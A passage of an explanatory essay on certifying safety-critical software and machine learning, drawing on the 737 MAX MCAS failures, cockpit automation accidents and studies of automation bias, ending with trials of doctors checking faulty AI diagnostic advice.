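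DO-178C requires a check that software requirements are clear, consistent and faithful to the aircraft-level requirements above them. McCormick and colleagues explain that it covers only the correctness of the software, and that a wider safety process assesses whether the specified behaviour is safe. If programmers choose a behaviour that the requirements do not mention, they must tell the safety engineers, who decide whether to add a requirement. The wider process failed for the Boeing 737 MAX.

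### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engine housings produced extra lift that pushed the nose up further. This made the controls feel lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, but certification rules require that the pilot have to pull steadily harder. To correct this, Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down.

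Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees, and only when the angle of attack and g-force were both high. After flight tests showed a similar problem at low speed, Boeing let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. MCAS then depended on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later.

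Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic trim software, in normal flight as a major failure condition rather than a catastrophic one. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew. Had Boeing rated the condition catastrophic, MCAS could not have relied on a single sensor, because the rules do not allow a single failure to be catastrophic.

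Boeing's test pilots tested unintended stabilizer movements in a simulator, but the NTSB found that the tests left out the sensor failure that would cause them. A failed sensor would also shake the pilot's control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the test pilots had an easier problem than a real crew would. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and called the result catastrophic.

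Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required that training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA group that decided on training agreed to the omission without knowing that MCAS now worked at low speed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

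On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who lost control. All 189 people aboard died. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer and landed safely.

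The FAA reminded airlines of the procedure and let the MAX keep flying. That December it estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew switched off the electric motor as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabilizer by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed all 157 people aboard, bringing the total to 346. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA did not lift its ban until November 2020.

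The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had not allowed for several alarms going off at once, and asked the FAA to make manufacturers account for this. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities found that Boeing had spread its information about MCAS over many documents, and that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete function. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing's employees and did not understand MCAS well enough to judge their work independently. For a novel feature, the FAA can write an issue paper, which sets out how the manufacturer must show the feature is safe. The reviewers believed an issue paper on MCAS would probably have exposed the danger.

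None of these findings concerns a programming error. MCAS received a false angle reading and moved the stabilizer as its requirements specified, so more tests of the code against those requirements would not have revealed the problem. Boeing corrected it by changing the requirements. MCAS now compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree, acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and cannot move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

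One related piece of software did depart from its requirements. An alert that the two sensors disagreed was supposed to work on every MAX, but it worked only on planes whose airlines had bought an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and postponed the fix. Indonesia's investigators listed the missing alert among the factors in the Lion Air crash, but a working alert would only have warned the crew, not stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down.

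### Requirements for a model that can do anything

Boeing's engineers could have written a correct requirement for MCAS. It is much less clear what a correct requirement would look like for a language model that customers may ask to plan a wedding, explain a contract or repair a database. The developer can write that the assistant "shall be helpful and avoid harm", but two sensible testers could disagree about whether an answer meets that requirement.

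More precise wording creates other problems. If the assistant must never explain how to make a poisonous gas, it can't warn somebody against mixing bleach with ammonia. An exception for safety warnings requires judgement again, because a poisoner can ask for a safety warning. Some limits, such as a ban on sending email outside the company, are easy to check, but they cover only a small part of what the assistant does.

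Even with a good requirement, tracing fails at the next step. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers can't link the weights of a large neural network to requirements because people can't interpret the weights. An inspector can point to the word AND in the spoiler code and ask why it is there, but nobody can name the requirement behind one of a model's billions of weights, or remove the weights that serve no requirement.

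Measuring coverage does not help either. Ordinary code has branches that run only in certain situations, and a good set of tests runs all of them. In a typical neural network, every artificial neuron runs on every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage while providing almost no evidence of how the network handles other inputs.

Zietsman attributes much of the difficulty to the randomness in models' answers. Randomness makes testing harder, but the problem would remain without it. A small network with fixed weights can give the same output every time it gets the same input, and engineers still can't trace its behaviour to requirements.

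Zietsman proposes applying aviation's discipline to the written instructions that companies give their AI agents. These are ordinary documents, so a reviewer can check whether each instruction comes with a test and whether the document includes criteria for when it needs review. He reports that 37% of such documents fell below a quality threshold, though the threshold comes from a framework he is promoting. The idea is sensible and takes little work, but a complete set of instructions does not show that the agent will follow them.

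### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation regulators have run into the same difficulty with much smaller models. EASA (2026) accepts that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data, so it asks for other evidence, which it calls learning assurance. Developers must show that their data are accurate and represent the conditions of use, that the model works on examples it was not trained on, and that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained.

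Developers must also declare the conditions in which the model is meant to work. A camera system that finds runways might be limited to paved runways in daylight. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's guide to EASA's latest concept paper, the agency treats these declared conditions as a "proxy" for tracing. This is weaker than tracing because it shows that the model was used where its developers intended, but not why it gave a particular answer.

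The FAA has moved more slowly towards general rules and prefers to learn from individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The agency plans to approve the fixed kind first. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network is level D software, and the FAA and Collins used an issue paper to agree on the necessary evidence, which the FAA never did for MCAS.

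The two regulators also disagree about what counts as good evidence. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning, as a counterpart to DO-178C, which covers ordinary software. The FAA worries that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and gives too little attention to the finished product. It wants measurements of the model itself, such as its expected error and how much its output shifts when an input changes slightly. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar complaint about DO-178C's predecessor.

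| Body | Where its work stands in late 2026 | Limits on machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EASA | Published its first proposed rules in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the rules to particular areas of aviation. | The first proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. Early guidance excluded levels A and B. |
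| FAA | Has a roadmap but no detailed rules, and settles cases through issue papers | Fixed models first, starting with low-risk uses |
| SAE and EUROCAE | Joint standard still a draft, due on 31 December 2026 | First version limited to levels C and D |
| ANAC (Brazil) | Issued a special condition for one Embraer system in December 2025 | Fixed networks that only warn the pilot |

The dates have slipped before. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the joint standard in mid-2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists three supporting documents for June 2027. The EASA proposal, which Ryan (2026) covers in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, leaves generative AI, including language models, for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

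In June 2026, EASA published a draft concept paper that goes further than its proposed rules, covering models trained by trial and error and systems that operate with nobody supervising them on the spot (EASA, 2026). The blogger's guide says the draft would allow language models under strict limits on how critical their job is, and puts artificial general intelligence outside what anyone can certify at present.

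ANAC, Brazil's regulator, wrote its special condition for an Embraer system that warns pilots when the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway. The system uses small neural networks with fixed weights and cannot operate the controls. Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) reports that in July EASA approved a runway-overrun alert for Embraer's E2 jets. That alert may or may not be the version with neural networks.

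Software at levels C and D can contribute to a major failure at worst, so limiting machine learning to these levels keeps it out of functions that could destroy an aircraft, if the severity rating is right. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as major, which corresponds to level C, so that rating alone would not have ruled out using a neural network for MCAS.

Researchers are looking at higher levels. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, took a hypothetical level A system that uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. They built their safety argument around three properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative for software that the usual standards do not suit:

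- intent, meaning that the specified behaviour is what people want
- correctness, meaning that the system does what its developers specified
- innocuity, meaning that anything else the system does is harmless.

DO-178C is strongest on correctness, but MCAS failed on intent. A language model has trouble with correctness, intent and innocuity, and perhaps most with innocuity, because it can do so much that nobody asked for. The FAA sponsored this research, but it is not FAA policy, and nobody has certified such a system.

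### Looking for hazards before writing requirements

Aviation engineers develop better requirements through hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a design could cause harm. In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues asked whether this could work for machine learning. They interviewed 30 people in the industry about how they managed social and ethical risks, then showed them two safety engineering methods and recorded their first reactions.

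Rismani and colleagues examined two methods of safety analysis. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through a system's parts or steps and work out how each could fail and what would follow. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, they look for harmful commands and decisions, including ones that occur when every part is working. Rismani and colleagues concluded that both methods could give structure to work that was often disjointed and inconsistent, but they also found serious obstacles to fitting such slow methods into an industry that releases products quickly.

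First reactions can't show whether a method finds hazards a team would otherwise have missed. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Rismani's group as evidence that both methods find hazards in machine learning, but adds that developers must keep monitoring the system after release.

Suppose a clinic uses an AI model to read patients' messages and mark the urgent ones for a nurse. STPA begins with the loss to prevent, which here is a patient being harmed by late treatment. The analysts then draw who controls what: patients write messages, the model marks the urgent ones, the nurse answers those first, and a manager sets the working hours. Next, the analysts ask how the model's one action, marking a message as urgent, could be dangerous.

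| How an action can be unsafe | Example at the clinic |
| --- | --- |
| The system does not take it when needed | The model does not mark a message about chest pain |
| The system takes it when it should not | The model marks so many routine messages that the nurse reaches the real emergency late |
| The system takes it at the wrong time | The model marks a message at 7 p.m., after the nurse has gone home |
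| The action ends too soon or lasts too long | The patient adds "thanks, sorry to bother you", and the model removes the mark |

Finally, the analysts look for causes and write requirements. For example, the clinic could require that every patient immediately sees an emergency number outside working hours, and that only a nurse can remove a mark. Testing the model's accuracy on single messages would reveal the unmarked chest pain and perhaps the excess marks, but not the other two problems. One of these is the evening case, in which the patient may die even though the model is right.

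If analysts had asked the second question about MCAS, they would have written down that it could push the nose down when the aircraft was not close to a stall. Boeing did consider that possibility but misjudged how pilots would cope. STPA prompts analysts to examine what the people in a system will see and believe, but the analysts can still get the answer wrong.

The method is also harder to use on a general AI agent. The clinic's model has one action and the table has four rows, whereas an agent that can run any command on a computer has more possible actions than anyone can list. Analysts can group them into categories such as deleting, sending and paying, but the analysis will be less complete.

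### Uses narrow enough to certify

Collins's altitude adviser is about the easiest case for certification. Its neural network replaces a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing power, so engineers can compare the two on as many test cases as they like. The network has few input variables, its weights stay fixed, and a pilot can ignore bad advice. Embraer's alert also does one job with fixed weights and leaves the decision to the pilot. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names detecting other aircraft as a likely next step. That task is harder to certify because there is no formula for what every aircraft looks like to a camera, so developers have to rely on labelled images.

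Outside aviation, a model that reads electricity meters or sorts parts on a conveyor belt could probably meet similar conditions. So could the clinic's message sorter, if the clinic limited it to certain kinds of message and had doctors agree on which ones were urgent. A general assistant could not, because nobody can state in advance what it is for. A company that uses a language model for a narrow job would be certifying it for that job only, and would have to reassess it whenever the job or the model changed, as MCAS's job did when Boeing expanded it to low speeds.

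A language model can also help build certified systems without being certified itself. EASA says that a tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. An AI agent could therefore write the spoiler code. Engineers would trace the code to its requirement and run the four tests, as they would if a person had written it, and they would still have to notice that an aircraft can land on one wheel.

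## How cockpit automation surprised its pilots

Boeing was wrong to assume that 737 MAX pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation of MCAS. Psychologists had been warning designers about such assumptions for decades. When an automated system works nearly all the time, the people supervising it have little to do until something goes wrong, and then they have to do the hardest part of the job. Much of the evidence for this comes from cockpits, and people who doubt that humans can supervise AI rely on it heavily.

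### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described most of the problem. It dealt mainly with industrial plants but took some examples from aircraft. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible, which leaves the operator with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These are usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

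Bainbridge argued that people can't monitor automation well. In laboratory studies, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if the designer installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to judge those decisions.

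Taking over from an automated system is difficult because skills fade without use. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be good at running it by hand. The operator also needs to understand what the process is currently doing, which takes time. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how the process was behaving. Someone who has to take over at once doesn't have that time, and probably faces an unusual problem that demands more skill than normal work.

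More reliable automation can leave pilots less prepared to take over when it fails. Suppose a fault that requires flying by hand occurs once in 20,000 flying hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year will face it about once in 25 years. If engineers make the fault ten times rarer, most pilots will never face it, and the few who do will have only their training to rely on. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

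In 1997 Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings published a well-known account of automation surprises, in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect and cannot at once explain. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, restate it for NASA. They list questions that pilots asked when describing incidents, such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Surprises are most likely when three conditions come together:

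- the system acts without an instruction from the crew immediately beforehand
- the crew does not fully understand how the system works in different situations
- the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

Crews usually discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for example when the aircraft flies through the altitude where they expected it to level off. They usually correct it without harm, but sometimes they have too little time.

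### Asiana 214 and the autothrottle

A mode is a setting that determines how an automated system responds to a given input. An airliner's autothrottle, which controls engine power, holds the speed the crew has chosen in one mode and does not adjust power in another. It can also change modes by itself in response to something else the pilots do.

Cockpit automation surprised the pilots of Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, as they approached San Francisco in clear weather on 6 July 2013. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes the sequence of events.

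1. The aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode that takes the aircraft to a chosen altitude. But the altitude then set was above the aircraft, so it began to climb.
2. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.
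3. At 500 feet the aircraft had slowed to 137 knots, the correct speed for the approach. But it was still slowing, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700.
4. At about 200 feet the crew realised that they were too low and too slow. They did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.
5. The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died.

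The crew unknowingly came close to restoring automatic speed control. Each pilot had a flight director, a display that shows where to steer. If both flight directors and the autopilot had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling speed. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the crew turned off both flight directors, but the two were never off together. Some pilots knew to switch both off and on again, but Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this informal practice.

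All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions were present. The autothrottle changed modes without a direct command, the pilot flying did not understand when it would stop protecting the speed, and the crew could learn of the change only by reading the display. But the mode only partly explains the crash. The airspeed was displayed to the pilots throughout, and the NTSB blamed them for mismanaging the descent and failing to monitor the speed. It said contributing factors included the automation's complexity, poor explanations of it by Boeing and Asiana, fatigue, and weak supervision by the instructor.

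Other pilots had lost track of a mode before Asiana's crew did. BEA describes how an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990 after an instructor entered an altitude instead of the rate of descent the other pilot had requested. The engines went to idle, the pilot kept raising the nose to stay on course, and the aircraft slowed until it could not recover. The crash killed 92 people.

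### The autopilot that pushed back at Moscow

Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can also "camouflage" a growing failure by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

On 11 February 1991, an Airbus A310 of the East German airline Interflug was landing at Moscow with 109 people aboard when a controller told the crew to go around because the runway was occupied. The crew selected the go-around mode, and the autopilot began the climb. According to BEA's summary, the pilot thought the nose was too high and pushed the control column forward.

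The column moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the horizontal stabilizer. The autopilot can also tilt the whole stabilizer, which has a stronger effect. On this aircraft, a firm push on the column normally disconnected the autopilot, but not in go-around mode near the ground. So the autopilot stayed on and tilted the stabilizer to raise the nose, counteracting the pilot's push. For a while, the effects of the elevators and the stabilizer roughly cancelled out.

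When the aircraft reached its selected altitude, the autopilot changed modes, and the pressure on the column finally disconnected it. The crew had manual control of an aircraft whose stabilizer and engines were both forcing the nose up, and the elevators were too weak to counteract them. According to BEA, the aircraft climbed steeply and stalled three times in a row. The pilot regained control by reducing engine power, and nobody was hurt.

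Investigators found no technical fault. Woods and Sarter report that designers often respond to such events by saying that the system "performed as designed". That was true at Moscow, but it is not very reassuring, since the design let a pilot and an autopilot counteract each other without the pilot realising it.

Three years later, a similar conflict killed 264 people. On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines A300-600 accidentally triggered the go-around mode while landing at Nagoya, and one of the pilots then engaged the autopilots. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the captain pointed out the mode on the display more than once. But selecting the landing mode directly did not cancel it, and the crew never got out of it. The first officer kept pushing the column forward to lower the nose while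 the stabilizer moved to raise it. When engine power increased, the nose rose to about 52 degrees and the aircraft stalled.

In a letter about the crash, the NTSB (1994) pointed out that the stabilizer moved almost silently under autopilot control and that the aircraft had no light to warn of the movement. On Boeing and Douglas airliners, pilots could disconnect the autopilot in several ways at any altitude. In June 1993, Airbus had offered a modification that would let a push of about 33 pounds disconnect the autopilot above 400 feet, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. The NTSB thought the crash would probably not have happened if the push had disconnected the autopilot or an alert had told the crew that the stabilizer was moving.

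### Checking less after long reliability

Researchers call it complacency when people check less on an automated system that has usually been right. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured it in 24 volunteers who were not pilots. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The volunteers were also supposed to catch any malfunction the system missed.

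For some volunteers, the system corrected a constant share of malfunctions, either 14 or 9 of every 16. For the others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Volunteers with the constant system caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for those whose system kept changing. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of the malfunctions the system missed.

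The second result suggests that the volunteers could recognise the malfunctions but were attending to something else, which is fairly reasonable when a system seems steady. The misses also came every few minutes, whereas an airline pilot may go years without seeing a serious autopilot failure and so has even less reason to expect one. Making automation erratic to keep people alert would be a poor solution. Bainbridge had already warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that was deliberately made to fail more often.

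In 1998, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues studied automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when other available information shows that it is wrong. They had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes mishandled an instruction such as a change of altitude. The pilots could have caught these failures by checking their displays, but they missed about 55% of them.

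The simulator also displayed a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other engine instruments showed nothing wrong. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire, the pilots agreed that such a message alone was not enough evidence of a fire. About two-thirds of them later falsely remembered seeing at least one other sign.

This was a small study, and pilots might be more careful on a real flight, since shutting down a simulated engine endangers nobody. The lack of danger is a weaker explanation for the false memories, which also suggest that asking people whether they checked is a poor way to find out if they did.

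Pilots can also check each other less over time. An investigation into a 1992 crash, cited by BEA, found that crews at one French airline were making fewer of the required callouts, the spoken announcements that let one pilot check what the other is doing. Nobody knew why or how far the practice had spread.

### Air France 447 and the sudden handover

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge of the Airbus A330. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. BEA's final report uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next.

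| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | The pilot flying took the controls and raised the nose. |
| 11 seconds | The other pilot said that they had lost the speeds. |
| About 30 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display became correct again. |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying kept raising the nose. |
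| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and the stall warning soon stopped. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings ended as the aircraft hit the sea. Everybody aboard died. |

To recover from a stall, a pilot must lower the nose. The stall warning made this harder to work out because it switched off when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again.

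The crew got little help during the handover. The aircraft's computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the messages on the display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and not the unreliable speed measurements themselves. The steering guidance also disappeared and came back several times, and BEA thought the guidance might have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up.

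The same fault also removed the protection by which an A330's computers normally stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. This protection depended on the airspeed measurements, so the crew lost it just when they had to fly by hand.

The co-pilots' training had not prepared them for this. They had practised stalls at around 10,000 feet, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. The margin before a stall is much smaller at high altitude, and pilots had no practice flying there by hand. The pilot flying had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but had made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, and would have spent most of the time in between supervising the autopilot.

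AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the investigators' finding of "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The crash was not inevitable, since other crews had lost their airspeed readings and landed safely. But BEA found that other crews had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, so it did not consider the lack of response to the first warning unique to this crew.

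### Which skills fade

Bainbridge expected both manual and mental skills to fade, but mental skills seem to fade more. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even though they said they seldom practised. They had much more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who kept thinking about the flight while the automation was flying tended to retain these mental skills better.

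That fits part of what happened on Air France 447, where the crew failed to work out what the aircraft was doing. But the pilot also handled the controls badly, and the experiment did not test startled pilots near the edge of a stall. In 2016, a larger study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann compared 126 airline pilots flying an approach by hand. Those with more recent practice flew more accurately, and this mattered more than how long ago they had trained. Pilots may therefore keep enough skill for an ordinary landing but lose the precision they would want in a difficult one.

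At the time of the Asiana crash, the airline's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its crews usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The NTSB concluded that the pilot flying was experienced but lacked critical flying skills.

### The FAA's two reviews

After the Nagoya crash, the FAA set up a team to examine how crews work with automated cockpits. Its 1996 report found that pilots often misunderstood what the automation would do and lost track of its modes. It also found that pilots differed on how much automation to use in unusual situations. The team made 51 recommendations covering design, training and regulation. Woods and Sarter, who took part, thought that separate fixes to a display or a checklist might help a little but would not address the larger problem of coordination between people and machines.

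A second review, published in 2013, examined 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, as well as pilots' reports and observations of ordinary flights. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* gives some of its figures:

| Problem | Accidents | Major incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation surprise | 23% | 45% |
| Errors in flying by hand | 60% | Not given |
| Selecting the wrong mode | 27% | Not given |
| Errors in using the flight management computer | Not given | 60% |

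A single accident could involve several of these problems. The figures also come from a selected group of accidents and incidents, so they do not mean that automation surprises cause 23% of all crashes, but they do show that the old problem persisted despite 17 years of attention. Barshi, a researcher at NASA, writes that people still struggle with the supervisory role.

### Why automation still makes flying safer

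Accident reports understate the benefits of automation because nobody investigates the flights on which it prevented a mistake. Olson, who reviewed the research for the US Air Force, writes that cockpit automation has made flying safer and more efficient but has also caused mode confusion and surprises. Woods and Sarter also accept that it has had safety benefits. The crash of Air France 447 is partly evidence for automation, since the aircraft stalled only after it lost its computerized stall protection.

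Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

In 2016, a student pilot on a training flight in Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the student's F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at the student to recover but got no response. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive, and the student woke up and survived. The Air Force and the manufacturer credit the system with saving more than ten pilots.

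This arrangement reverses the usual roles, with the pilot flying and the computer monitoring. Computers can monitor without getting bored, and the danger is narrow enough for engineers to specify. The system activates only at the last moment, so it seldom interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose. The pilot can also override it. Such systems still depend on good data, and the 737 MAX showed how dangerous an automatic correction can be when a sensor is wrong.

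Pilots also make up for automation's problems far more often than accident reports suggest. Woods and Sarter found that crews and airlines had developed many workarounds for awkward systems, and the FAA's 2013 review found that pilots frequently deal with risks before they become serious. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers tend to treat variability in how people work as a liability, even though many of their own solutions succeed because of it. Removing the pilot to prevent human error would also remove the pilot's ability to correct these problems.

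### What airlines changed, and whether it works

Airliners display their active modes at the top of the main flight display, and many airlines require pilots to read changes aloud. After the Asiana crash, the NTSB asked the airline to reinforce these callouts. The callouts help only if pilots look at the display and understand it. In 2007 Sarter and two colleagues tracked the eyes of 20 experienced 747 pilots in a simulator and found that they often missed automatic mode changes, or saw them but didn't understand what they meant.

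A callout can fail in the same way. In 1993 a Boeing 747 approaching Tahiti began an automatic go-around because it had reached the end of its programmed descent. One pilot announced the new mode, but neither discussed it. The other held the thrust levers back by hand until one lever slipped just before touchdown and its engine went to full power. The aircraft ended up in the lagoon, but nobody was hurt.

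Airlines have also encouraged more flying by hand. The FAA recommended this in 2013, six months before the Asiana crash. Haslbeck and Hoermann's results suggest that flying by hand more often should improve pilots' control of the aircraft, although their study compared pilots without assigning any of them extra practice. Casner's results suggest that airlines should also have pilots practise navigating and diagnosing faults without automation, because those skills had faded more.

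US airlines must now train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to cope with unreliable airspeed readings. The way pilots practise also matters, as a 2013 experiment by Casner and colleagues showed. The 18 airline pilots in the study handled emergencies well when they were presented as in standard training, but responded much less consistently when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. The BEA had already made a similar criticism of the training pilots received before the Air France 447 crash.

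Unpredictable training seems to help pilots handle surprises. In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues gave ten pilots varied and unpredictable problems in a simulator, while ten others practised in a predictable order. The first group did better when a new problem surprised them. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the study had only 20 pilots. It also does not show how they would respond a year later.

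Other remedies change the aircraft so that pilots have less to remember. After Nagoya, the NTSB asked the FAA to require that the autopilot disconnect at any height when a pilot pushes on the controls, and BEA recommended that pilots keep priority over automatic systems in all circumstances. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, asked designers to aim for "minimizing surprises and uncertainties" as well as reliability, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB*. Nobody has measured how many crashes each remedy has prevented. Accidents of this kind are rare, and airlines introduced the new training while manufacturers were also changing the aircraft.

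## Whether people catch the mistakes of AI systems they supervise

Doctors who consult a language model and programmers who approve an AI agent's commands have a job a bit like that of a pilot watching an autopilot. If they behave like the pilots and volunteers in the cockpit experiments, they will check the system less as they get used to it, and they will lose some of the skill they need to check it. There is strong evidence that people miss many of AI's mistakes, but mixed evidence that they lose skill.

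### Doctors with faulty advice

One way to measure reduced checking is to give doctors advice that contains deliberate mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports such a trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. A randomly chosen half saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

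Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with faulty advice averaged 73.3%. The faulty advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the difference between the averages. The advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice left doctors worse off than no advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations with and without AI. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients and saw an AI assistant's suggestions in a random selection of them. The assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor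 listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. Presumably some cases mislead both people and software, so only the 17-point difference could be due to the assistant's influence, and that difference could also be due to chance. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

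An earlier experiment on mammograms found a much larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the medical evidence, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the supplied rating was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. A real product would probably make fewer errors, but its users would then have less reason to check its ratings.

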